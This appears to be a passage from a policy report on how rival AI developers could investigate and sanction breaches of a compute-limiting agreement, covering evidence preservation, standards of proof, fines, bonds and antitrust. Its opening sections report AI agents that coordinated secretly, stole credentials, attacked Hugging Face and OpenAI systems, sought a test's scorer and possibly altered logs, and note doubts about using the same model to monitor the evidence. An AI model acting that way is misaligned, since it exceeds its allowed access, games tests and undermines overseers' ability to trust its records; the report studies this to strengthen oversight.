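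OpenAI's technical report agrees with the outsiders on the main points. Two models took part, an unreleased research model did most of the work, and the agents coordinated through an unauthorised channel. But both reports rely on records that OpenAI collected, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Hugging Face's own evidence is a better check. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in the files of OpenAI's agents, and its investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server.

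Accounts differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. In late July, Fortune (2026) described them as seeking answers to the test, and OpenAI reported that they had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mostly looking for information about the scorer, because they already had a way to produce the answers. METR and Redwood's explanation is probably better, since they had read many of the agents' written reasoning steps.

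They could not check several important matters:

- **OpenAI's decisions.** Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, an alert led staff to one of the tests, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. This comes from OpenAI's own report. The outsiders' terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response.
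- **Other periods and targets.** Agents had begun leaving one another messages in May, and they went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The outsiders looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July and did not examine whether agents had attacked other organisations for unrelated purposes.
- **The integrity of the records.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter it. The investigators thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.
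- **Their own analysis.** The AI agents that read most of the material for them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the joint report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though the investigators' private report had more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. They also admit they worried that a harsh process would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and say this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redactions, but not their substantive conclusions.

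This shows that a small team can learn a great deal in four weeks with a company's help, but it is weak evidence of what a team could learn about a contested breach. OpenAI wasn't accused of breaking an agreement with other developers, and no penalty depended on the result. A developer facing a large penalty could have stopped after handing over the first 80 records. It might also have refused to repeat the test that showed how incomplete the records were. In a compute case, there would probably be no company like Hugging Face with its own evidence.

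### Preserving the evidence

The developer should be ordered to stop deleting relevant records as soon as a formal investigation opens. The order would cover job logs, power readings, cloud bills, internal messages, training code, the model's weights and the copies saved during training. The investigator could copy everything, but few developers would let their weights be taken off-site. Leaving everything with the developer protects its secrets but makes tampering easier.

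A cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from a file, offers a way around this problem. In practice, any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. The developer would give the investigator the fingerprints on the first day and keep the files. If a log later failed to match its fingerprint, the investigator would know that somebody had changed it. The fingerprint can't show whether the log had already been falsified, so logs should also go to a separate system every day, before anyone has reason to alter them. The falsified records in the Hugging Face case show why this precaution matters when AI agents do the work being logged.

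Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle. A saved copy of a model with 500 billion parameters, including the data needed to resume training, takes up about 7 terabytes. A thousand such copies would cost very roughly $140,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices. By comparison, renting 100,000 chips for the 26-day training run in the earlier example would cost about $125 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Preserving evidence can conflict with security. After the attack, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. These were reasonable precautions, but METR and Redwood could not question the model that had done most of the damage. An agreement should require the developer to copy a compromised machine before wiping it, if it can do so safely, and to allow supervised tests of a model even after restricting access to it.

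### Access to sites and staff

Investigators could work remotely, under supervision at the developer's offices, or with their own accounts on its systems. Remote access is the cheapest and lets the developer choose what investigators see. Giving them their own accounts would reveal the most but also create the greatest risk of a leak. Supervised work at the developer's offices is a reasonable compromise if the investigators, not the developer, choose which records to open.

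The completeness test from the Hugging Face inquiry would work well here too. An investigator could pick random chip-hours from cloud bills or power readings and ask the developer to show which job used each one. As with re-running random pieces of declared work, a few dozen picks would very probably expose a large gap in the logs. The developer might invent a job to fill the gap, but it would then have to produce matching code, data and results.

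Staff may not speak freely with a company lawyer in the room, but they may expose themselves to a lawsuit if they have no lawyer at all. NTSB witnesses can bring a representative of their choice, and the parties could adopt the same rule and pay for the lawyer from a common fund. The exceptions to employees' confidentiality agreements would have to cover these interviews.

### The right to reply

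The investigator should tell the accused developer what it is suspected of, show it the main evidence and let it comment on the draft findings, but should not reveal a whistleblower's identity. In a small team, even the content of a tip may reveal who sent it, so the investigator should look for other evidence of the same facts and show the developer that instead.

Letting the developer reply to draft findings makes them more accurate. METR and Redwood sent OpenAI several drafts, made corrections in response to its comments, and extended their findings considerably after it supplied more data. But the developer should not be able to edit the findings. It could ask the investigator to remove a trade secret, and a neutral lawyer could settle any disagreement over that request within two days. If the developer still disputed a finding, the investigator would leave it unchanged and publish the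 developer's objection beside it.

### How sure must the investigator be?

Legal systems use several standards of proof. American prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Some serious allegations, such as fraud, often require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between those two. The investigators who blamed Syria's air force for chemical attacks used "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than a criminal court's.

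The right standard depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a breach occurred, *W* the harm from wrongly finding a breach, and *M* the harm from missing a real one. Finding a breach does less expected harm than clearing the developer when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If wrongly finding a breach is as harmful as missing a real one, the threshold for a finding is a 50% probability that the breach occurred. If a wrong finding is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. The standard of proof should therefore rise with the consequences of the finding. Reasonable grounds could be enough to demand records, the balance of probabilities could justify deducting the excess from the developer's next ceiling, and clear and convincing evidence could be necessary before the other parties declare a material breach.

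Suppose that 100,000 chips did covered work for a whole quarter, and the investigator can establish only that they ran at between 38% and 42% of their rated performance, with every value in between equally likely. The total then lies between 2.99 × 10²⁶ and 3.30 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chance that the developer exceeded the sample ceiling of 3 × 10²⁶ is about 96%, but the chance that it exceeded the ceiling by more than the 5% tolerance is only about 48%. If the developer reported the excess in time, the investigator could not find a breach even on the balance of probabilities. If it reported nothing, the tolerance wouldn't apply, and the evidence would probably meet the strictest civil standard.

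A dishonest developer could exploit any standard by destroying the records that would prove a breach. American courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. A compute agreement could go further and presume a breach if a developer deletes records after a preservation order or refuses access for more than two days without a valid reason. The developer could rebut the presumption with other evidence. This rule would be harsh on a company that loses data through a real fault, but without it the most serious violators would have the most to gain from obstruction.

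### The finding and its publication

The investigator should be able to reach one of four findings: a breach, no breach, not enough evidence despite full cooperation, or not enough evidence because the developer obstructed the inquiry. A yes-or-no finding would force the investigator to treat an honest developer with poor logs the same as a dishonest one with missing logs.

An agreement can't fully adopt the NTSB's separation of causes from liability, because the other parties need to know whether the developer broke its promise. But an investigator could establish what happened and whether it exceeded the limit, and an arbitrator could then decide what the developer owed. A separate technical report could explain the cause, such as a faulty scheduler, without naming individual employees. As with a breach notice, a contract could bar only the parties, not outsiders, from using that report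 in a lawsuit.

Keeping a finding secret would protect the developer's plans and might make it more willing to cooperate, but it would also prevent investors, employees and governments from reacting. Full publication would put the most pressure on the developer and reveal the most to competitors. A sensible middle course is to give the parties the full finding with trade secrets removed, and to publish a short summary that names the developer and includes the rule it broke, the approximate size of the breach and the developer's reply. If the investigator clears a developer whose case has become public, that result should appear just as prominently.

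### Inspections in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a small fraction of the sample ceiling. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

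Each country would first have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and a technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. A country that discovered a forbidden training run would have to report and stop it. Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and countries would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation.

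The draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but appears to reverse its voting rule. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, must approve inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by encouraging both countries to gather intelligence independently. Companies can't replace blocked inspections with spy satellites, so this would be a bad rule for them to copy.

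| Provision in the draft treaty | Would it suit a contract between companies? |
|---|---|
| Register of chips, with regular updates | Yes, but the auditor should hold it, since it reveals each developer's capacity |
| Notice before moving chips | Yes; approval of every move would be excessive |
| Stopping a forbidden run on discovery | Yes, with the model saved so that training can resume |
| Supervised review of data, with no removal of storage devices | Yes, almost unchanged |
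| Embedded auditors and protected whistleblowers | Yes, if employment contracts allow for them |
| Home country may observe interviews of its researchers | No; the equivalent would be an employer listening to its own staff |
| Consensus before a challenge inspection | No; the accused could block it |
| Assuming that an unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence | Only in part; a contract could presume a breach but needn't presume a motive |

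The treaty's provisions on evidence would suit an agreement between developers better than its provisions on authority. Chips and logs are much the same whoever owns them, but the treaty relies on governments' powers to pass laws, search buildings and watch foreign countries. Its limit of 16 H100s would also be pointless for companies that run hundreds of thousands of chips and want to keep training large models.

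### A sample timetable

The following timetable is an example for a serious suspected breach of the sample compute clause. Day 0 is the day the formal investigation opens.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| −3 | The auditor sends the developer written questions |
| −1 | The developer's answers are due |
| 0 | The auditor or a party opens the investigation, and the developer stops deleting records |
| 1 | The developer delivers fingerprints of its logs, saved copies and weights |
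| 2 | The uninvolved parties' last chance to stop the investigation by unanimous vote |
| 3 | The investigators enter the site and may order the disputed job to pause |
| 3–14 | They examine records, interview staff and repeat some of the work |
| 10 | The developer's full written reply is due |
| 17 | The investigators send the developer their draft findings |
| 22 | The developer's comments are due |
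| 26 | All parties receive the finding |
| 30 | The investigators publish a summary with the developer's reply |
| 60 | If the developer challenges the finding, an arbitrator decides |

The power to pause a job matters because the finding can arrive as late as the end of a 26-day training run. Without a pause, 100,000 chips could add another 30% of the quarterly ceiling between day 0 and day 26. A pause would deprive the developer of the chips for 23 days, a loss of about $110 million at $2 per chip-hour, unless it could use them to serve customers instead. If the investigators cleared the developer, the other parties could share its proven losses, which would also discourage them from making weak accusations.

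METR and Redwood took 28 days from agreeing on their questions to publishing, and they were working with a company that wanted them there. An investigator who has to argue over every log would probably need longer. The parties could allow one extension of 14 days, and keep the job paused throughout if the developer had caused the delay.

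## Which sanctions would deter a breach?

An investigator's finding will deter nobody if a developer gains more from a breach than it loses when the others find out. A developer that cared only about money would multiply the penalty by the chance of having to pay it and compare the result with the gain. The breach doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the probability that the other parties detect and prove the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. Suppose that a secret training run gives a developer a head start worth $2 billion. (This figure is invented, like the other sums in the worked examples below.) With a 60% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least $3.3 billion. With a 20% chance, it has to be $10 billion.

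Delay weakens a penalty. A developer that can earn 10% a year on its money will treat a fine due in two years as about 17% smaller, so the fine has to be 21% larger to have the same effect. The fine can be smaller if the developer also loses its head start, for example by having to delete the model. The developer then gains only if the breach goes undetected, so the condition for deterrence becomes *p* × *F* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the breach.

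| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the developer keeps the head start | The same fine, due in two years | Fine needed if the developer loses the head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.2 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 60% | $3.3 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $12.1 billion | $8 billion |

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 formal model of this reasoning implies that rare checks and enormous fines are the cheapest way to deter, because catching offenders costs money while a fine only moves it from one party to another. This approach suits AI developers poorly, because a company can't pay more than it has and an enormous fine does great damage when the finding is wrong. Criminologists have also found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, although a company's board may weigh penalties more deliberately than an individual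 offender does.

Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence too, because a developer that might be fined even if it complies has less reason to comply. If *f* is the chance of a false finding against an innocent developer, the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *G*. With 60% detection and a 5% chance of a false finding each quarter, the minimum fine needed to deter a breach rises to about $3.6 billion, and an innocent developer can expect to lose about $730 million a year. Few boards would sign an agreement on those terms. If a proper investigation cut the chance of a false finding to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to about $67 million a year.

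### The threat of ending the agreement

Developers deal with one another every quarter, so losing the agreement is itself a penalty. Suppose the agreement is worth $600 million a year to a developer, in lower spending and lower risk, and any proven breach ends it. At 10% interest, an agreement with no end date is worth $6 billion today. If the chance of detection is 60%, the developer expects to lose $3.6 billion by cheating, which is more than the $2 billion head start, even without a fine. But if the developer expects the agreement to collapse within a year anyway, ending it early costs only about $550 million, so the threat does little to deter cheating.

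The parties may also end the agreement by mistake. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members see only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when demand is weak. In their model, when the price drops below a set level, every member raises its output for a fixed time, and then they all cooperate again. This threat can stop everyone from cheating, but weak demand still sometimes triggers the punishment. The members can't excuse those cases, because then nobody would fear the punishment.

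The same would happen with compute. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, and any alarm lifts all the ceilings for the next quarter, the chance of an unnecessary suspension is about 23% per quarter. Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rate cuts that chance to about 1.2%, or roughly one unnecessary suspension in 20 years. Green and Porter's other lesson is that suspensions should have an end date, so that a mistake interrupts the agreement for a few months instead of ending it.

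How often the auditor checks also matters. Researchers study this with inspection games, in which an inspector chooses whether to pay for a check and the other side chooses whether to cheat. If a check always exposes a breach and the fine is $4 billion, the developer has nothing to gain from a $2 billion head start once the auditor checks at least half of all quarters. With an $8 billion fine, checking one quarter in four would be enough. But if the auditor decides afresh each time, the larger fine leads to fewer checks and just as many breaches. An auditor that finds nothing will be tempted to save money by checking less, until cheating becomes common enough to make checks worthwhile again. The parties can avoid this by fixing the rate of checks in the contract, a little above the rate that makes cheating unprofitable.

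*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two profit-seeking AI firms would slow down without a contract. In its model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. Both firms race when that risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

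Secrecy makes it harder for firms to hold back. If a firm can hide its progress for a time *L*, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full development speed, the firm can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival responds. With *g* = 0.6, six months of secrecy gives a lead equal to 2.4 months of full-speed progress, while one month gives about 12 days. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the period of secrecy. Their model has only two firms, and nobody has measured the risk on which its results depend, but the point about secrecy doesn't depend on the exact size of that risk.

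### Gan's agreement clock

A penalty also has to come early enough to make a difference. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development if the only penalty for cheating is that the other country starts developing again. In the scenario, one country leads the other by six months. They agree to stop improving their models for 36 months but keep buying chips, and their stock of compute doubles every six months.

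Because the stock of compute keeps growing during a pause, the leader has less and less time to discover cheating and respond. A follower that secretly resumes research on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of compliance, the gap in capability is the same, but the follower has four times the compute, so it needs only 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months.

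Gan then asks whether countries gain more from cooperating than they lose to the monitoring needed to deter cheating. In the example, each country gets 2.5 points if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time and 1.0 if it does. Cheating no longer benefits a country once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. This is easy to achieve at first, when the leader has 12 months to notice, and the monitoring takes about 0.9 points from each country. As that time shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% requires more intensive monitoring, which takes more points. By month 18.9 the loss reaches 1.5 points, which is all that either country gains from cooperating. After that, both would rather race.

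The month depends heavily on the chosen inputs, as Gan's own variations show.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control over AI in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
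| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth it |
| Both countries also commit to equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Developing the most advanced AI at full speed takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

Gan says that there is no evidence for how much the countries are assumed to value survival and control, and that the dates aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although Gan calculates that a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first. The model also leaves out false findings, and so omits the main danger in Green and Porter's model.

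For companies, the mechanism is more useful than the dates. The training run in the earlier examples takes 26 days on 100,000 chips. If the developer's stock of chips doubles every six months, the same run would take 6.5 days after one year and about three days after 18 months, which is roughly how long investigators in the sample timetable take to enter the building. A compute agreement would therefore need faster checks each year, or a limit on the number of chips as well as on their use. AI developers are also closer rivals than the two countries in Gan's main example, which shortens the time to respond, but they can impose penalties other than restarting the race.

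### The range of sanctions

The table lists sanctions roughly from mild to severe. The times run from the investigator's finding.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | How fast? | Who else does it harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The auditor or investigator | Days | Employees, and other developers if the public blames the whole industry |
| Closer inspection | The auditor | Days | The other parties, if they share the cost |
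| Forfeited bond | A bank that holds the money | Days | Almost nobody |
| Liquidated damages | An arbitrator or court, if the developer won't pay | Months, sometimes years | Few people, unless the developer can't pay its other debts |
| Court order | A judge or arbitrator | Days for a temporary order | Customers, if it interrupts a service |
| Loss of access to a model | The developer that supplies the model | Hours | Customers whose products depend on it |
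| Loss of compute | A cloud provider or chip maker | Hours for rented chips, months for new ones | Customers, and the supplier itself |
| Release of the others from their limits | The other parties | At once | Everyone whom a faster race endangers |
| Government penalty | A regulator or court | Usually years | Few people if it is a fine, customers if it bans a product |

Publicizing a breach takes almost no resources, but the effect is hard to predict. A finding that a developer broke its word may worry business customers, and a listed company's share price can fall the same day. But the finding may also advertise that the developer has a stronger model than anyone else. Publicity therefore works better against breaches that make a developer look careless than against those that make its technology look impressive.

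Closer inspection is a good first response to a breach because it reduces the fine needed to deter the next one. If weekly audits raise the chance of catching that breach from 20% to 60%, the necessary fine falls from $10 billion to $3.3 billion. The developer also loses staff time and some privacy. It would be sensible for any proven breach, including an accidental one, to trigger a year of these audits automatically.

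### Bonds, damages and the rule against penalties

A bond is money that each developer sets aside when it signs and loses if it commits a breach. The developer could deposit government bonds with a bank and keep the interest. It could instead buy a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay as soon as it receives a specified document, such as the investigator's finding. Delay would hurt the accused developer, because it would have to sue to get the money back. The drawback is that bonds could tie up a lot of money, almost $17 billion if five developers each deposited $3.3 billion.

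Liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the contract, don't require a developer to set money aside, but the other parties may have to go to court or arbitration to collect. The unions that took two clothing brands to arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord waited more than a year for settlements.

The bigger obstacle is that American courts won't enforce a contract term that punishes. They uphold a fixed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, especially where that loss would be hard to prove, but strike it down if it is plainly larger than the loss. They apply the same test to a bond. One reason is that contract law is meant to put the injured party where it would have been without the breach, while punishment is left to the state and comes with the protections of a criminal or regulatory case. Another is that a large penalty gives the party that would collect it a reason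 to hope for a breach, or even provoke one.

This rule can make damages too low to deter a breach. Suppose a breach gives one developer a head start worth $2 billion and costs the others $2 billion in lost sales. A court would award $2 billion. With a 60% chance of detection, the developer would expect to pay only $1.2 billion, so it would still profit from the breach. Deterring it would take damages of about $3.3 billion, and a judge would treat the extra $1.3 billion as a penalty.

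The parties can narrow this gap by setting compensation at the rivals' combined losses, which may exceed the cheat's gain. If each of four rivals stood to lose $900 million, compensation would come to $3.6 billion, which is enough to deter a breach that has a 60% chance of being detected. The parties should estimate these losses when they sign the agreement and record their method. They should also scale the sum to the size of the overrun, because a court will distrust a clause that sets the same sum for a 6% overrun as for a 60% one.

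They could also choose English law, which is more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing. The court asked whether the charge was out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and accepted that keeping spaces free for shoppers was such an interest. Keeping rivals within a compute ceiling might also qualify, but no court appears to have considered anything similar.

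A court order to stop the breach avoids this problem because it doesn't put a price on breaching. American courts usually prefer to award money, so the contract should say that money can't make up for a forbidden training run. That statement doesn't bind the judge, but it often helps to get the order.

### Taking back the head start

Removing what a developer gains from a breach may deter it better than increasing the penalty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, supports this with a model of three competing labs. In the model, the final stretch of AI development takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 if they follow a common rule. Most of the difference comes from the contest to be first. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. These results depend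 on assumed numbers, but they suggest that a developer with no prospect of keeping its lead would have much less reason to cheat.

The US Supreme Court has taken back part of such a gain. An agreement between Kansas and Nebraska gives each state a fixed amount of water from a river they share, and in 2005 and 2006 Nebraska used about 17% more than its share. In 2015 the court ordered Nebraska to pay Kansas $3.7 million for its losses and another $1.8 million out of what Nebraska had gained. The court reasoned that water was worth more to farmers in Nebraska than in Kansas, so compensation alone might not stop Nebraska from taking too much again. The case is unusually similar to a compute overrun, but it concerned an agreement between states that Congress had approved. Judges are more reluctant to take a company's profits for breaking an ordinary contract. The ruling also came more than eight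 years after Nebraska had used the water.

There are several ways to take back a head start in AI:

- **Deleting the model.** In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition software it had developed using customers' pictures without proper consent. Deletion is quick, but the engineers still remember what they learned.
- **Sharing the results.** The developer could have to give the other parties the research that came out of the forbidden run. This would remove the lead completely, but it would also put a possibly dangerous capability in more hands and reward the rivals for accusing one another.
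- **Lowering the next ceiling.** Under the sample compute clause, a developer that reports a small excess loses the same amount from its next allowance. For a concealed excess, the deduction could be larger. At 60% detection it should be about 1.7 times the excess, and at 20% five times. A developer that secretly went 8% over would then lose 13% or 40% of its next quarter's compute.

Lowering the developer's compute ceiling for the next quarter seems the most promising sanction, because the breach and the penalty are both measured in compute and nobody has to put a dollar value on a head start. It fails only if the extra compute lets the developer win the race before that quarter begins.

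### Cutting off models and compute

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models on 29 July 2025. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's terms of service barred customers from using Claude to build competing products, and a spokesman said OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was industry standard and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

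Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access without going through a judge or arbitrator. That made the sanction immediate, but it also meant that Anthropic decided on its own accusation and benefited from the result. The sanction had little visible effect, since OpenAI released GPT-5 nine days later. Losing a rival's model only inconveniences a developer that has a good one of its own. If the parties to an agreement rely on access to each other's models for safety testing, a complete cut-off would harm that work, so the exception Anthropic announced for it is worth copying.

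Losing compute would hurt a developer much more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers enforce rules by restricting service to customers who break them, much as airlines must refuse to board certain passengers. They think providers could already tell large training runs from other work and measure the compute used, mostly from information they hold for billing. A provider could therefore stop a forbidden run without shutting off the chips that serve the developer's customers, which would spare most of the bystanders.

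Heim and colleagues wrote about government rules and based their case on a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Without legal backing, a cloud provider that cut off a paying customer could be sued for breach of contract. Each developer's cloud contracts would therefore have to let the provider suspend training after an investigator finds a breach. Developers that own their data centres would escape this sanction. If the developers jointly asked a supplier to stop dealing with one of them, they would also face antitrust problems.

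### Releasing the other developers

The remaining parties can always answer a material breach by dropping their own limits, without anyone's permission. This can be automatic, like the snapback of sanctions in the Iran deal. For a smaller breach, they could match the excess. If one of five developers exceeds the sample ceiling by 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each of the other four could exceed it by the same amount the next quarter.

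Fully releasing the other four developers from their ceilings should be a late resort. The breach adds 2% to the total compute that the five may use in a quarter, and releasing the others adds another 8%. If the purpose of the agreement is to slow the whole field, the punishment does four times as much harm as the offence. Lowering the cheat's next ceiling restores the balance between competitors without adding any compute. Full release makes sense only once the cheat refuses a smaller penalty, because the others would then be holding back for nothing.

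### Penalties from governments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can block a foreign purchase of an American company or allow it on conditions. When T-Mobile, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, wanted to merge with its competitor Sprint, it signed a security agreement with the government. In August 2024 the committee announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking that agreement. In 2020 and 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. T-Mobile blamed technical problems after the merger and said the data had never left the law enforcement community.

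The committee's penalty against T-Mobile was the largest it had ever imposed, but T-Mobile takes in that much revenue in about seven hours. The penalty also came three to four years after the breach. Under the rules, the committee could have imposed a penalty as large as the value of the merger, which was tens of billions of dollars, but it chose a tiny fraction of that.

The design of these agreements is more encouraging than the size of that fine. The law requires them to be effective, verifiable, and capable of being monitored and enforced, a former CFIUS negotiator explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The White House Accord falls well short of that standard. The negotiator says any government lawyer would strike out its words "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has breached a term worded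 that way. Companies accept stricter wording from CFIUS because they want the government to approve a deal. A government that wanted enforceable limits on compute could similarly attach them to something developers want, such as federal contracts or permits for data centres.

The FTC, which polices companies' false promises to consumers, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi 2026, in *Scoop*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November the FTC had taken no formal action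 against either company.

The request for marketing materials matters most here, because it lets the FTC compare what the companies told the public with what they did. In 2023, the agency similarly asked OpenAI for its public statements about its products' abilities and risks (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*). That inquiry doesn't appear to have led to a public case.

ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order first, and large fines follow if the company violates it, as Facebook did. Because the FTC protects customers, it would also have trouble using a promise that only competitors had seen. Developers that want its help should publish their commitments and mention them to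 buyers.

An investigation can burden a company even without a fine. Anthropic warned in the papers for its planned stock market listing that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, Infobae reports. State governments can use similar laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk.

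The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over their models' cyberattacks. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report, gives the maximum fine under the AI Act as 3% of a company's annual sales. The law has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources think the attacks could count as a failure to assess risks.

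The next table compares these sums with companies' sales. The developer with $50 billion in sales is hypothetical.

| Penalty | Amount | Compared with annual sales |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS penalty on T-Mobile, 2024 | $60 million | Less than 0.1% |
| FTC penalty on Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion | About 9% |
| Maximum under the EU AI Act for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide sales | $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in sales; about $6 billion for Meta and $12 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent, at 2025 sales |
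| Maximum under California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% for a developer with $50 billion in sales |
| Maximum under New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.002%, then 0.006% for the same developer |

Only the FTC's penalty on Facebook and the European maximum for the largest companies exceed the $3.3 billion needed to deter a breach with a 60% chance of detection. A fine based on sales reaches that level once a company sells about $110 billion a year. Such a fine is less of a deterrent to a young developer whose sales are small compared with what investors expect it to earn, and who may have the most to gain from a head start. None of these laws limits compute, so a developer that exceeded a compute limit set by private agreement would owe nothing under them unless it had also misled the public or broken a legal duty.

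### Would anyone impose the largest penalties?

A penalty deters a developer only if the developer believes someone will impose it, and the largest penalties are the least credible. A fine that bankrupts a developer pays its rivals little and leaves its customers without service. A supplier that stops deliveries loses a very large customer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Data centre builders and lenders are counting on that money, and they would press a judge or regulator to settle for a smaller penalty. The T-Mobile case suggests that officials hold back even when far less is at stake.

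The objection is stronger in Gan's model, where the leader's threat to restart after discovering a breach is credible only if the leader prefers a dangerous race to letting the follower get ahead. In the main example, which sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40%, the leader does prefer to race, by 1.0 points to 0.6. When Gan uses the 80% risk that the paper's scenario implies, the leader would rather wait, and the follower knows it. The threat then becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

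Fudenberg and Koh's result is more hopeful. In their model, a firm that is ahead chooses to stop when the danger is high enough, even while its rival is catching up. Which model fits better depends on whether developers believe the danger would hurt them too. Several of their leaders have said it would, but they have kept building.

The objection is strong against bankruptcy-sized fines, full cut-offs and mutual release, but much weaker against penalties that nobody has to decide to impose. For example, a bank that holds a bond pays when it receives the finding, and a formula lowers the next quarter's ceiling. These penalties continue unless the other parties agree to stop them, and those parties lose little by letting them run. A series of moderate penalties also leaves the developer something to lose at each stage, whereas a company that already faces ruin has no reason to stop cheating.

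Moderate penalties deter a breach only if detection is likely. If the parties think $2.5 billion is the most anyone would collect, they need an 80% chance of catching a breach worth $2 billion to deter it. That penalty would not deter a breach worth $3 billion even if detection were certain, so the agreement would then depend on stopping the training run before it finishes.

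## Can competing companies lawfully make and enforce such an agreement?

A compute ceiling is a promise among competitors to do less than they could, and antitrust law bans many such promises. No American court appears to have ruled on a pacing agreement. Older cases suggest that developers could share an auditor with fairly little legal risk, but that a joint ceiling would be much riskier without the government's backing. Jointly punishing a developer that broke the ceiling could be even riskier.

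### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

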